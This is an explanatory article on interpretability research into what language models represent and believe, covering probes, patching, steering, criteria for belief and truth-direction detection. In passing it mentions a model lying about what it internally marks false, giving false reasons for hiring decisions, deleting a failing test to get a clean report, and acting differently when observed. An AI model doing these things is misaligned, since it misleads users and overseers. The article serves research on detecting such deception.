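# What language models represent, know and believe: evidence and formal models

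## What does it mean for a model to represent a proposition?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they answer factual questions well enough that people often say a model "knows" or "believes" something. Researchers disagree about whether those words fit. The disagreement is partly philosophical, about what a belief is, and partly empirical, about what happens inside the network between the question and the answer. Most of the evidence on the empirical question comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what these systems do in terms people can understand.

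Knowing what a model represents can help people detect deception, correct errors and predict behavior. A model may assert something that its own internal states mark as false, and a reliable way of reading those states would expose the deception. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a related worry that a model interviewing job applicants could base its recommendation on race or gender while giving quite different reasons in writing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, point out that a model that lacks a fact needs more training data or a larger network, whereas a model that has stored the fact but fails to recall it needs changes in later training. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that someone who knows a system's goals and how it represents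 the world can often predict what it will do.

### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the prompt "Oslo is in", for example, each word might be one token. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which applies attention and then a feed-forward network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps in detail. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the network computes how relevant every token up to that point is and gathers a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance. The vector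 at "in" can therefore carry information about Oslo. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Some researchers liken it to a memory in which patterns in the input retrieve stored information.

Both steps add their result to the vector that was there before. If x is the vector at the start of a layer, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

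x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier tokens. The running sum at each token is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it, so researchers usually look there for what a model has computed so far.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary were only "Norway", "Sweden" and "banana", with scores of 5, 2 and 0, the exponentials would be about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, and the probabilities roughly 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. To write a longer text, the software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

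A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Weights are the multipliers inside the network, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the network computes from a particular input using those weights, so they vary across prompts and tokens. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through trillions of words of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to the token that came next. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using sample conversations and human rankings of answers.

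A network trained to predict tokens may also learn to keep track of which cities lie in which countries, because this would help it to predict text. Finding out whether a given model does this requires examining it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. One example is concluding that a network does nothing but predict tokens because it was trained to predict them.

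### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a declarative sentence says. "Oslo is in Norway" and the Norwegian "Oslo ligger i Norge" have few words in common, but they express the same proposition, which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists other roles philosophers give propositions, such as being the objects of belief, and warns that a single kind of thing may not be able to fill them all. A language model could process a sentence without representing the proposition it expresses. If the model completes the English sentence but fails on every paraphrase and translation, it has probably learned only a string of words.

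A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. One can believe that Oslo is in Norway, hope that it is, or suppose it for the sake of argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones, which differ in direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire is for the world to match it. Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in rain today is 0.25 gives rain a one-in-four chance.

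The probability a model gives a token need not be its credence in a proposition. Suppose that after "Oslo is in" a model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over "the", "southern" and "Scandinavia". The remaining 0.4 doesn't indicate doubt about where Oslo is, since each of those words can begin a true continuation. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that getting from token probabilities to credences in propositions is an intractable "bridging problem".

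Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active now, from dispositional ones, which can become active when needed. A sleeping geographer still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations would encode occurrent ones. A model writing a sorting program may therefore have "Oslo is in Norway" encoded in its weights but not in its activations. Most interpretability tools work on activations, so they can detect a fact while it is active, but failing to find it on one prompt doesn't rule out that the weights encode it.

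Knowing which concepts are active is also not enough to identify the proposition a system represents. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a list that contains *Oslo*, *Norway* and *in* fits both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Norway is in Oslo". Even knowing the whole proposition doesn't tell us the system's attitude to it. A system that represents an outbreak of war may believe that war has broken out, suppose it in order to reason about the consequences, or have it as a goal.

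Chalmers uses a broad category, generalised propositional attitudes, that doesn't require a mind. This lets him avoid the objection, which many people raise, that a machine without a mind can have no attitudes at all. On his account even a thermostat has generalised attitudes, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. But if a thermostat qualifies, learning that a language model does too tells us little about the model. How much more a state must do to count as a belief is a separate and contested question.

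### Four claims about one fact

When people say that a model "knows" that Oslo is in Norway, they may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it amounts to | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is encoded | The weights store it in some form | The model completes a familiar text about Oslo correctly |
| It can be retrieved | A suitable prompt brings it from the weights into the activations | "Norway" is recoverable from the activations, or the model answers varied questions correctly |
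| It affects behaviour | Activations that carry the fact change what the model outputs | The output changes when researchers alter those activations |
| The model says it | The model asserts it in its text | The text itself |

Each of these can hold without the next. For example, a model's training text might mention Oslo in only one sentence, from an old gazetteer. Given the opening words, the model reproduces the sentence, including "is in Norway". But when asked "Which country is Oslo in?", it guesses Denmark, and nothing in its activations indicates Norway. The model encodes the fact, but this question does not retrieve it, and perhaps no ordinary question would.

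Real models show something close to this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about half of those people and tested them on the other half. With one fixed biography per person, the models could recite the texts, but their accuracy on the questions could be close to zero. It improved greatly when the training data told each life in several different ways. Calderon and colleagues tested much larger models. They count a fact as encoded if a model, given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, reproduces it in more than half of its gradable answers. They count it as recalled if the model correctly answers four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of the facts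 without written or hidden reasoning before the answer. Both definitions are purely behavioural, so that the test works on models whose weights are secret. The results show that the answer depends on how one asks, but not where inside the network the fact gets lost.

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a packing list for Oslo. The activations at "Oslo" carry the information that the city is in Norway, but the assistant still recommends bringing euros, because it recommends euros for any European city. If researchers changed the activations to place Oslo in Sweden, the list would stay the same, because the model retrieved the fact but did not use it.

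In the last case, a user tells the model to play a character who insists that Oslo is in Sweden. The model answers "Sweden" whenever the subject comes up. But when asked to work out the character's holiday budget, it converts everything into Norwegian kroner, so the fact that Oslo is in Norway still affects its output even though its direct answers contradict it.

Role-play is not the only reason a model may fail to state a fact it has stored. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose score on open trivia questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 after further training, although it picked the right answer from a list about as often as before. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found correct answers among a model's improbable outputs, which a method that always picks the most likely token would miss. A model can also state something it has not stored. If its prompt says "Velmark is in Norway",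 it can repeat the sentence on request, though Velmark is a made-up town and the model's weights hold nothing about it. So a model's assertions, silences and errors are poor evidence of what it has stored.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small separate classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Let h be the activation vector at one layer, say at the last token of "Oslo is in Norway". A linear probe has a vector w of the same length, and its output is

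p = sigmoid(w·h)

Here w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. With h = (2, −1) and w = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2.5 and p is about 0.92. Researchers fit w, usually together with a constant term, on examples with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, and then test it on other statements. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the probe has no access to the prompt. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because of the large body of evidence, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) mentions, that language models represent many features as directions in activation space. Another reason is that a more powerful probe might learn to solve the task by itself. Even a simple probe shows only that the information can be decoded, and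 Zhang and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

Researchers often measure a probe's quality by its AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). For a truth probe, this is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose that three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike AUROC, accuracy requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, this probe gets three of the five statements right. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it depends only on the ranking, but for the same reason a high value does not make the scores usable as probabilities. For example, a probe whose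 scores all lay between 0.01 and 0.02 could still have an AUROC of 1.

Activation patching tests whether an activation contributes to an output. A researcher runs the model on "Oslo is in the country of" and saves the residual stream at "Oslo" in some middle layer. The researcher then runs the model on "Madrid is in the country of" and replaces the activation at "Madrid" in the same layer with the saved one. If "Norway" becomes the most likely next token, the saved activation carried something the answer depends on. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the information is. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known variant by Meng and colleagues (2022), who added noise to the words "Space Needle" until a model no longer placed the tower in Seattle, then restored the clean activations piece by piece. The model recovered the answer mainly when they restored feed-forward blocks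 at the name's tokens in earlier layers, or attention blocks at the final token in later layers. Such results vary with the prompts and the quantity measured. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier methodological work that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution in a particular set-up but does not fully explain the model's algorithm.

Steering adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The weights do not change, and the effect ends when the addition stops. Usually, v is the average activation over prompts that have some property minus the average over prompts that lack it. This difference may capture more than the intended property. If all the true statements in the sample happened to be about famous cities, v would mix truth with fame, and steering with it would affect both.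 Successful steering also shows only that this direction can change the output, not that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation largely agree that a state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and that the system must use that information in its further processing. Probes test whether a state carries the information, while patching and steering test whether the model uses it. A representation must also be able to be wrong, and these tools can help test for misrepresentation if a theory of content supplies a standard of correctness. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the internal state as "plural", and shifting that state towards "singular" corrects the verb, there is some evidence that the model had misrepresented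 the subject.

Researchers could run the same test on a model that places Oslo in Sweden. Suppose a probe finds "Sweden" in the activations at "Oslo", and shifting them towards "Norway" corrects the answer. The researchers could then ask the model about the city's currency, language and royal palace. If those answers change too, the altered state behaves like a proposition about a city. If only the country name changes, they may have found only a tendency to write "Sweden" after "Oslo is in".

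## What would make an internal state count as a belief?

Suppose researchers find a state in a model that carries the information that Oslo is in Norway, and altering that state changes what the model writes about the city's currency and language. The state might be a belief, a supposition the model uses for one calculation, or a detail in a story it is writing. Telling these apart requires an account of what a belief is, and existing accounts disagree about whether to look for beliefs in what a system does or in what happens inside it.

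### Interpreting a stranger

In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how one could work out what a person believes, wants and means without already knowing any of these. Davidson called this radical interpretation. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter has only the person's behaviour, including speech, as evidence, while Lewis's has every physical fact about the person, including the state of the brain. Lewis did not think anyone could do this in real life, because nobody knows a brain that well. People come much closer with a neural network, since they can read every weight and activation.

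Either interpreter must start with an assumption. If a stranger says the same sentence whenever it rains, we naturally take it to mean that it is raining, but this assumes that the stranger is usually right about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter therefore assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true. Lewis's version allows for the mistakes that we would have made with the same evidence and upbringing.

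Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires is just behaving in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain. Beliefs and desires explain behaviour together. Someone who takes an umbrella probably believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, and neither attitude alone would explain taking the umbrella. Representationalists think that a belief is an internal state that can be true or false, affects behaviour, and plays a particular role in the system. On their view, two systems that behave alike could have different beliefs.

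Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. They are less sure that models have beliefs, because almost every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they think it is an open question whether models have such dispositions.

### Bets, scores and agents

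Economists have ways of getting honest credences out of people. If someone can have a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and picks the first, that person presumably thinks P more likely. To get a number, one can pay people by the Brier score. Someone who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If the person's real credence is c, the expected payment works out as

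1 − c + 2cx − x²

The expected payment is highest when the announced probability x equals the person's credence c. For example, someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7, but only 70 cents from claiming to be certain. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of this works on a language model. A model can't receive the money it is promised, and there is little reason to think it would care about money. Decision theorists can also reconstruct a person's credences and desires from a rich enough pattern of preferences, but it is unclear whether models have preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models do not plan for the long term and have few ways of acting on the world.

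That last point no longer holds. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, which are language models connected to software tools. These agents split a goal into subgoals, edit many files, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. Their choices can work like bets. Suppose an agent has to fix a crash and has time to inspect only the date parser or the network code. If it opens the parser, it seems to think the fault is more likely to be there. It stands to gain success at the task, which it does pursue. The inference still assumes that the agent wants to fix the crash and that both modules are equally easy to inspect, and it shows only which location the agent considers more likely, not how likely. Scoring rules remain a doubtful way to reveal credences, because they work only on someone who wants a good score. A developer could use the Brier score as a reward in training,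 but this might teach the model new habits of reporting without revealing the credences it already had.

Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications in attributing beliefs and desires to agents: users set their goals, each session starts afresh, and their dispositions may be a patchwork left by pretraining, later training and instructions. The first seems the least serious, since employees also pursue goals set by others and their actions still reveal what they believe. The patchwork of dispositions matters more, because inferring a belief from an action requires knowing what the action was for.

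They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. One possible reply is that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs, though a short session may contain too little behaviour to show what those beliefs are. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its words vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. If so, its internal states should stay the same while its answers change, which researchers can check by examining those states.

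### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for a mechanism by which the model internally tags a sentence as true or false and uses that tag in generating text. Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers decode be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. If the decoded states are credences, they should do well by a strictly proper scoring rule. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. If a supposed belief state were often wrong and the errors never hurt performance, calling it a belief would explain nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, which would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods,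 but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of belief because researchers can measure it only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. "Oslo is in Norway" is true, but also easy to verify online and accepted by nearly everyone. A probe could detect any of these properties and score equally well. Some probes that seemed accurate have failed on sentences containing negations.

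Coherence concerns how the decoded beliefs fit together. Credences should obey the laws of probability, and two sentences that mean the same should get the same credence. A decoding method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". If swapping the two halves changed the result, it would be hard to say what the model believed. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a state that tracked what is true in a carefully plotted novel could pass every test of coherence without being a belief about the world.

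Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across topics. A direction that marked truth for sentences about cities but falsehood for sentences about numbers would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the benefit of researchers, who want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers nobody knows and so need a probe fitted on known answers to carry over. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each topic would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Many features unrelated to truth are also uniform. For example, a direction that marks a grammatical subject as plural may work equally well in sentences about cities and sentences about plants.

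Use is the requirement that the model draw on the state as one draws on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain picks the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now picks the newspaper, which would still give some protection, the state seems to have been guiding the choice. An answer of "apple", or gibberish, would be harder to interpret, since the intervention might have damaged the model.

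Use is difficult to test because a belief's effects depend on the rest of the system. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things. Use is easier to test for grammar, because changing the state that represents a subject's number from plural to singular should make a singular verb more likely. There is no comparable rule for what a model should write after it stops believing something. Goals also affect the output, so a state's influence on behaviour doesn't by itself make it a belief.

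Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria by training linear probes on activations from the residual stream and from individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention step. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

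This is the most direct evidence so far that one kind of internal state can do reasonably well on all four criteria. The result for use is probably the least secure, because successful steering doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, let alone that it does so in the way one relies on a belief. The moderate coherence also matters, because we need coherence to justify speaking of the model's view of a question rather than its reaction to a sentence.

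The criteria also don't cover how beliefs persist or change over time. People's beliefs mostly stay the same from day to day, and on the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should adopt the credences they previously had conditional on E. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must meet any such standard. This question matters more for an agent that works for hours than for a chatbot that answers one question. If an agent finds at step 10 that a file is corrupt but relies on the file at step 200, it is hard to say that the agent believed throughout that the file was corrupt.

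### Belief or working assumption?

A defence lawyer may plan a whole case on the assumption that the client is innocent without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that an acceptance could meet the same criteria as a belief: it may be true, fit with other acceptances, occur across topics and guide what the system does. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is practically at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish the two, and argue that researchers should study how models behave in many settings. They suggest varying a model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can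 see.

They take the lesson from neuroscience, and one of their cases is the weakly electric fish. These fish sense objects through an electric field, and when two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole body of the fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such broad signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

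The argument shows that behaviour can tell researchers what to look for inside a model, but it is less clear that behaviour alone could settle whether a state is a belief. Suppose an agent treats "this file is unused" as true when tidying a test copy, but checks again before deleting the file from a live system. It may have accepted the proposition without believing it. But an agent with a steady credence of 0.95 would do the same, because a 5% risk is worth taking in a test copy but not in a live system. An internal measure would help to tell these explanations apart if it could show whether the agent's credence changed when the stakes rose. Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

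### Could a text predictor have beliefs at all?

Some sceptics think it is pointless to look for beliefs in language models. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge, because predicting sequences is basically all it does. A similar idea lies behind the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues made famous. The argument commits the redescription fallacy, since it infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Herrmann and Levinstein compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and, as a by-product, left them able to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. For this reason, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) treats the question of whether models have beliefs as largely empirical.

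Goldstein and Levinstein add that training may even strengthen the case for representation. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever evolution or a similar process selected it to track. A toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving things because responding to them helped toads catch flies. Training similarly selects weights that reduce prediction error. But the weights that best predict text may track what people write, which differs from the truth wherever a misconception is popular. The reply therefore shows that a text predictor could have beliefs about the world, but not that any particular internal state is a belief.

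Another objection is that words mean nothing to a system that has never encountered the things they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a brilliant octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. They argue that when the other islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus can't understand the message because it has never encountered such a thing. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the link between a representation and its object can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes a model's activations. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, since falling pressure causes both. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but note that it could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, much as scientists do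 about things they can't see. Many current models also take in images, so the objection in its original form doesn't apply to them.

If models only stored answers, there would be less reason to credit them with reasoning about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for clock times. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect from memorisation. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and was accurate on new examples too. This shows that such networks can move beyond memorisation, but it does not show which of a large chatbot's answers are memorised.

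The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be something its holder can revise in response to strong evidence. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so the facts stored in them seem to fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to new information within a conversation. By Helton's standard, a model's active representation of "Oslo is in Norway" might therefore be a belief even though the corresponding fact stored in its weights is not.

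### Logging what a system thinks

Chalmers hopes to avoid some of these disputes by using the generalised attitudes described earlier, which don't require a mind. The long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would take the computational facts about an AI, and perhaps about its surroundings, and list the AI's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be endless, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests listing only active attitudes or letting users search for the ones they care about. Nobody has yet built a broad and reliable thought logging system, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

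There may also be no single correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, revives an argument from W. V. O. Quine and Davidson that several incompatible sets of attitudes can fit all the evidence about someone. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. It may want correct code and believe the test is faulty, or it may want a clean report and believe the test is sound. We could look for further evidence by showing the agent proof that the test is sound and seeing whether it restores it, or by checking what its activations indicated about the test before the deletion. But two interpretations might still fit equally well after every such check. They would then also predict the same behavior in every situation, so the choice between them would matter little for most safety purposes.

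A log of attitudes can also leave out differences that affect behaviour. Suppose one network stores both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Norway or Sweden", while another stores only "Oslo is in Norway" and infers the longer sentence when asked. Both would get the same entry in the log for the longer sentence, but if researchers erased "Oslo is in Norway" from each, only the first network could still say that Oslo is in Norway or Sweden. Chalmers would allow a log to record the mechanism behind each attitude where possible, and accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better. The case for attitudes is that they give a system's reasons in terms people can follow, and apply to many systems with different mechanisms. They may be enough for someone checking why an agent deleted a test, but editing a network's weights requires knowing how the network stores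 its attitudes.

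## Can the truth of a statement be read from a model's activations?

A log of a system's beliefs would have to show at least which statements the system treats as true. Since 2022, researchers have tried to identify these by giving models true and false statements and searching the activations for a pattern that separates the two. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) illustrates how tracking truth could help a model predict text. "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably be followed by text calling it an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about the other planets.

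### Probes trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly from tables. For a true statement about hydrogen they took the atomic number from hydrogen's own row, and for a false one they took it from another element's row. They ran each statement through a model, recorded the 4,096 activations h at one layer, and trained a small neural network to turn them into a probability of truth:

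z₁ = relu(W₁h + b₁)

z₂ = relu(W₂z₁ + b₂)

z₃ = relu(W₃z₂ + b₃)

probability of truth = sigmoid(w·z₃ + b)

The relu function replaces negative numbers with zero, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ have 256, 128 and 64 entries. Azaria and Mitchell always tested the classifier on a topic they had left out of its training. Its accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for another, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they gave the weaker model a few solved examples and asked it directly whether statements were true, its accuracy was about 54%. The same classifier also scored 54% when given sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, so a general summary of the wording was not enough.

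Most later work uses linear probes. The simplest kind comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They average the activations over true statements to get μ⁺ and over false ones to get μ⁻, and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

probability of truth = sigmoid(θ·x)

Here x is a statement's activation minus the average over the whole dataset, and θ is the estimated truth direction. Logistic regression, the more usual method, finds the direction that best separates the training examples, which can be a worse estimate of the truth direction. If the truth direction overlaps with the direction for another feature, such as sentence length, the direction that logistic regression finds tilts away from truth to reduce the interference. When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark make the same correction without changing θ by scoring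 each statement with θᵀΣ⁻¹x. Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within the true and false groups.

To decide where to put the probe, they used activation patching. They asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then swapped in activations from the same prompt about Toronto. The swap changed the model's answer when made at the city's name, around the full stop that ends the statement, or at the very end of the prompt. They chose to have the probes read activations at the full stop. In the two larger models they tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, which have little in common with number comparisons except that some are true and some are false.

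True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so the probes may be detecting likely text instead of truth. Negated statements help distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model Marks and Tegmark tested gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 across their statements about cities and −0.63 across the negated versions. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such negated statements, but the truth probes did not.

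### How the word "not" can reverse a probe

The early classifiers failed on negation, and a simple geometric model shows how this can happen. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the activation for a statement as

a = m + tG + tnP

where m is the average activation for the topic, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. P is a polarity-sensitive direction. It points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

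Suppose activations have only two entries, with m = (0, 0), G = (1, 0) and P = (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative sentences below gets θ = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). A probe trained on all four sentences gets θ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

| Statement | t | n | Activation | Score, trained on affirmatives | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
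| Oslo is in Sweden | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Oslo is not in Sweden | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Oslo is not in Norway | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. It gives "Oslo is not in Norway" a 99.8% probability of being true (sigmoid(6)). In general, its score for a true negated statement is 2(|G|² − |P|²), so it misclassifies negated statements when P is longer than G, gives true and false ones the same score when P and G are equally long, and classifies them correctly when G is longer.

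*Still no lie detector for language models* reported this failure before the explanation existed. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model and tested six probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had done well on affirmative statements, but five of the six did worse than chance on the negated ones. Probes trained on all the affirmative statements plus 550 negated statements about companies still did poorly on negated scientific facts. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such probes may have picked up close association between terms, like that between "Beijing" and "China", instead of truth. Close association would correlate with truth in affirmative statements such as "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in negated ones such as "Beijing is not in China".

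The reversal is almost complete in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small recent model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements and got an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements, so the model's activations did contain information about their truth.

Bürger and colleagues estimate G and P by fitting the formula to the recorded activations with least squares. They also built a classifier that uses G and a separate direction marking whether a sentence is negated. It multiplies the score along G by the square root of the number of tokens, because scores shrink in longer statements. On topics left out of training it was 94% accurate, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated sentences. Diverse training data seems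 to matter more here than the classifier's design. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither was trained on, accuracy fell to 75% for their classifier and 70% for logistic regression.

They then tested the classifier on lies. In one scenario, a model plays an estate agent who needs a sale and knows that the house has termites. The classifier distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But the scenario mentions the termites, so the classifier may have detected a contradiction between the reply and the prompt. A lie that contradicts only information the model has stored would be a harder test.

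### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe on labels requires people who know the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search, a method designed to work without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts from yes-or-no questions and writes each one out with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The activations for the two versions differ partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. A linear probe then assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two penalties,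 averaged over all questions:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. The confidence loss is necessary because a probe that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly consistent. But because of it, a probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a total loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a total loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs toward 0 and 1 however uncertain the model may be, so they shouldn't be read as the model's credences.

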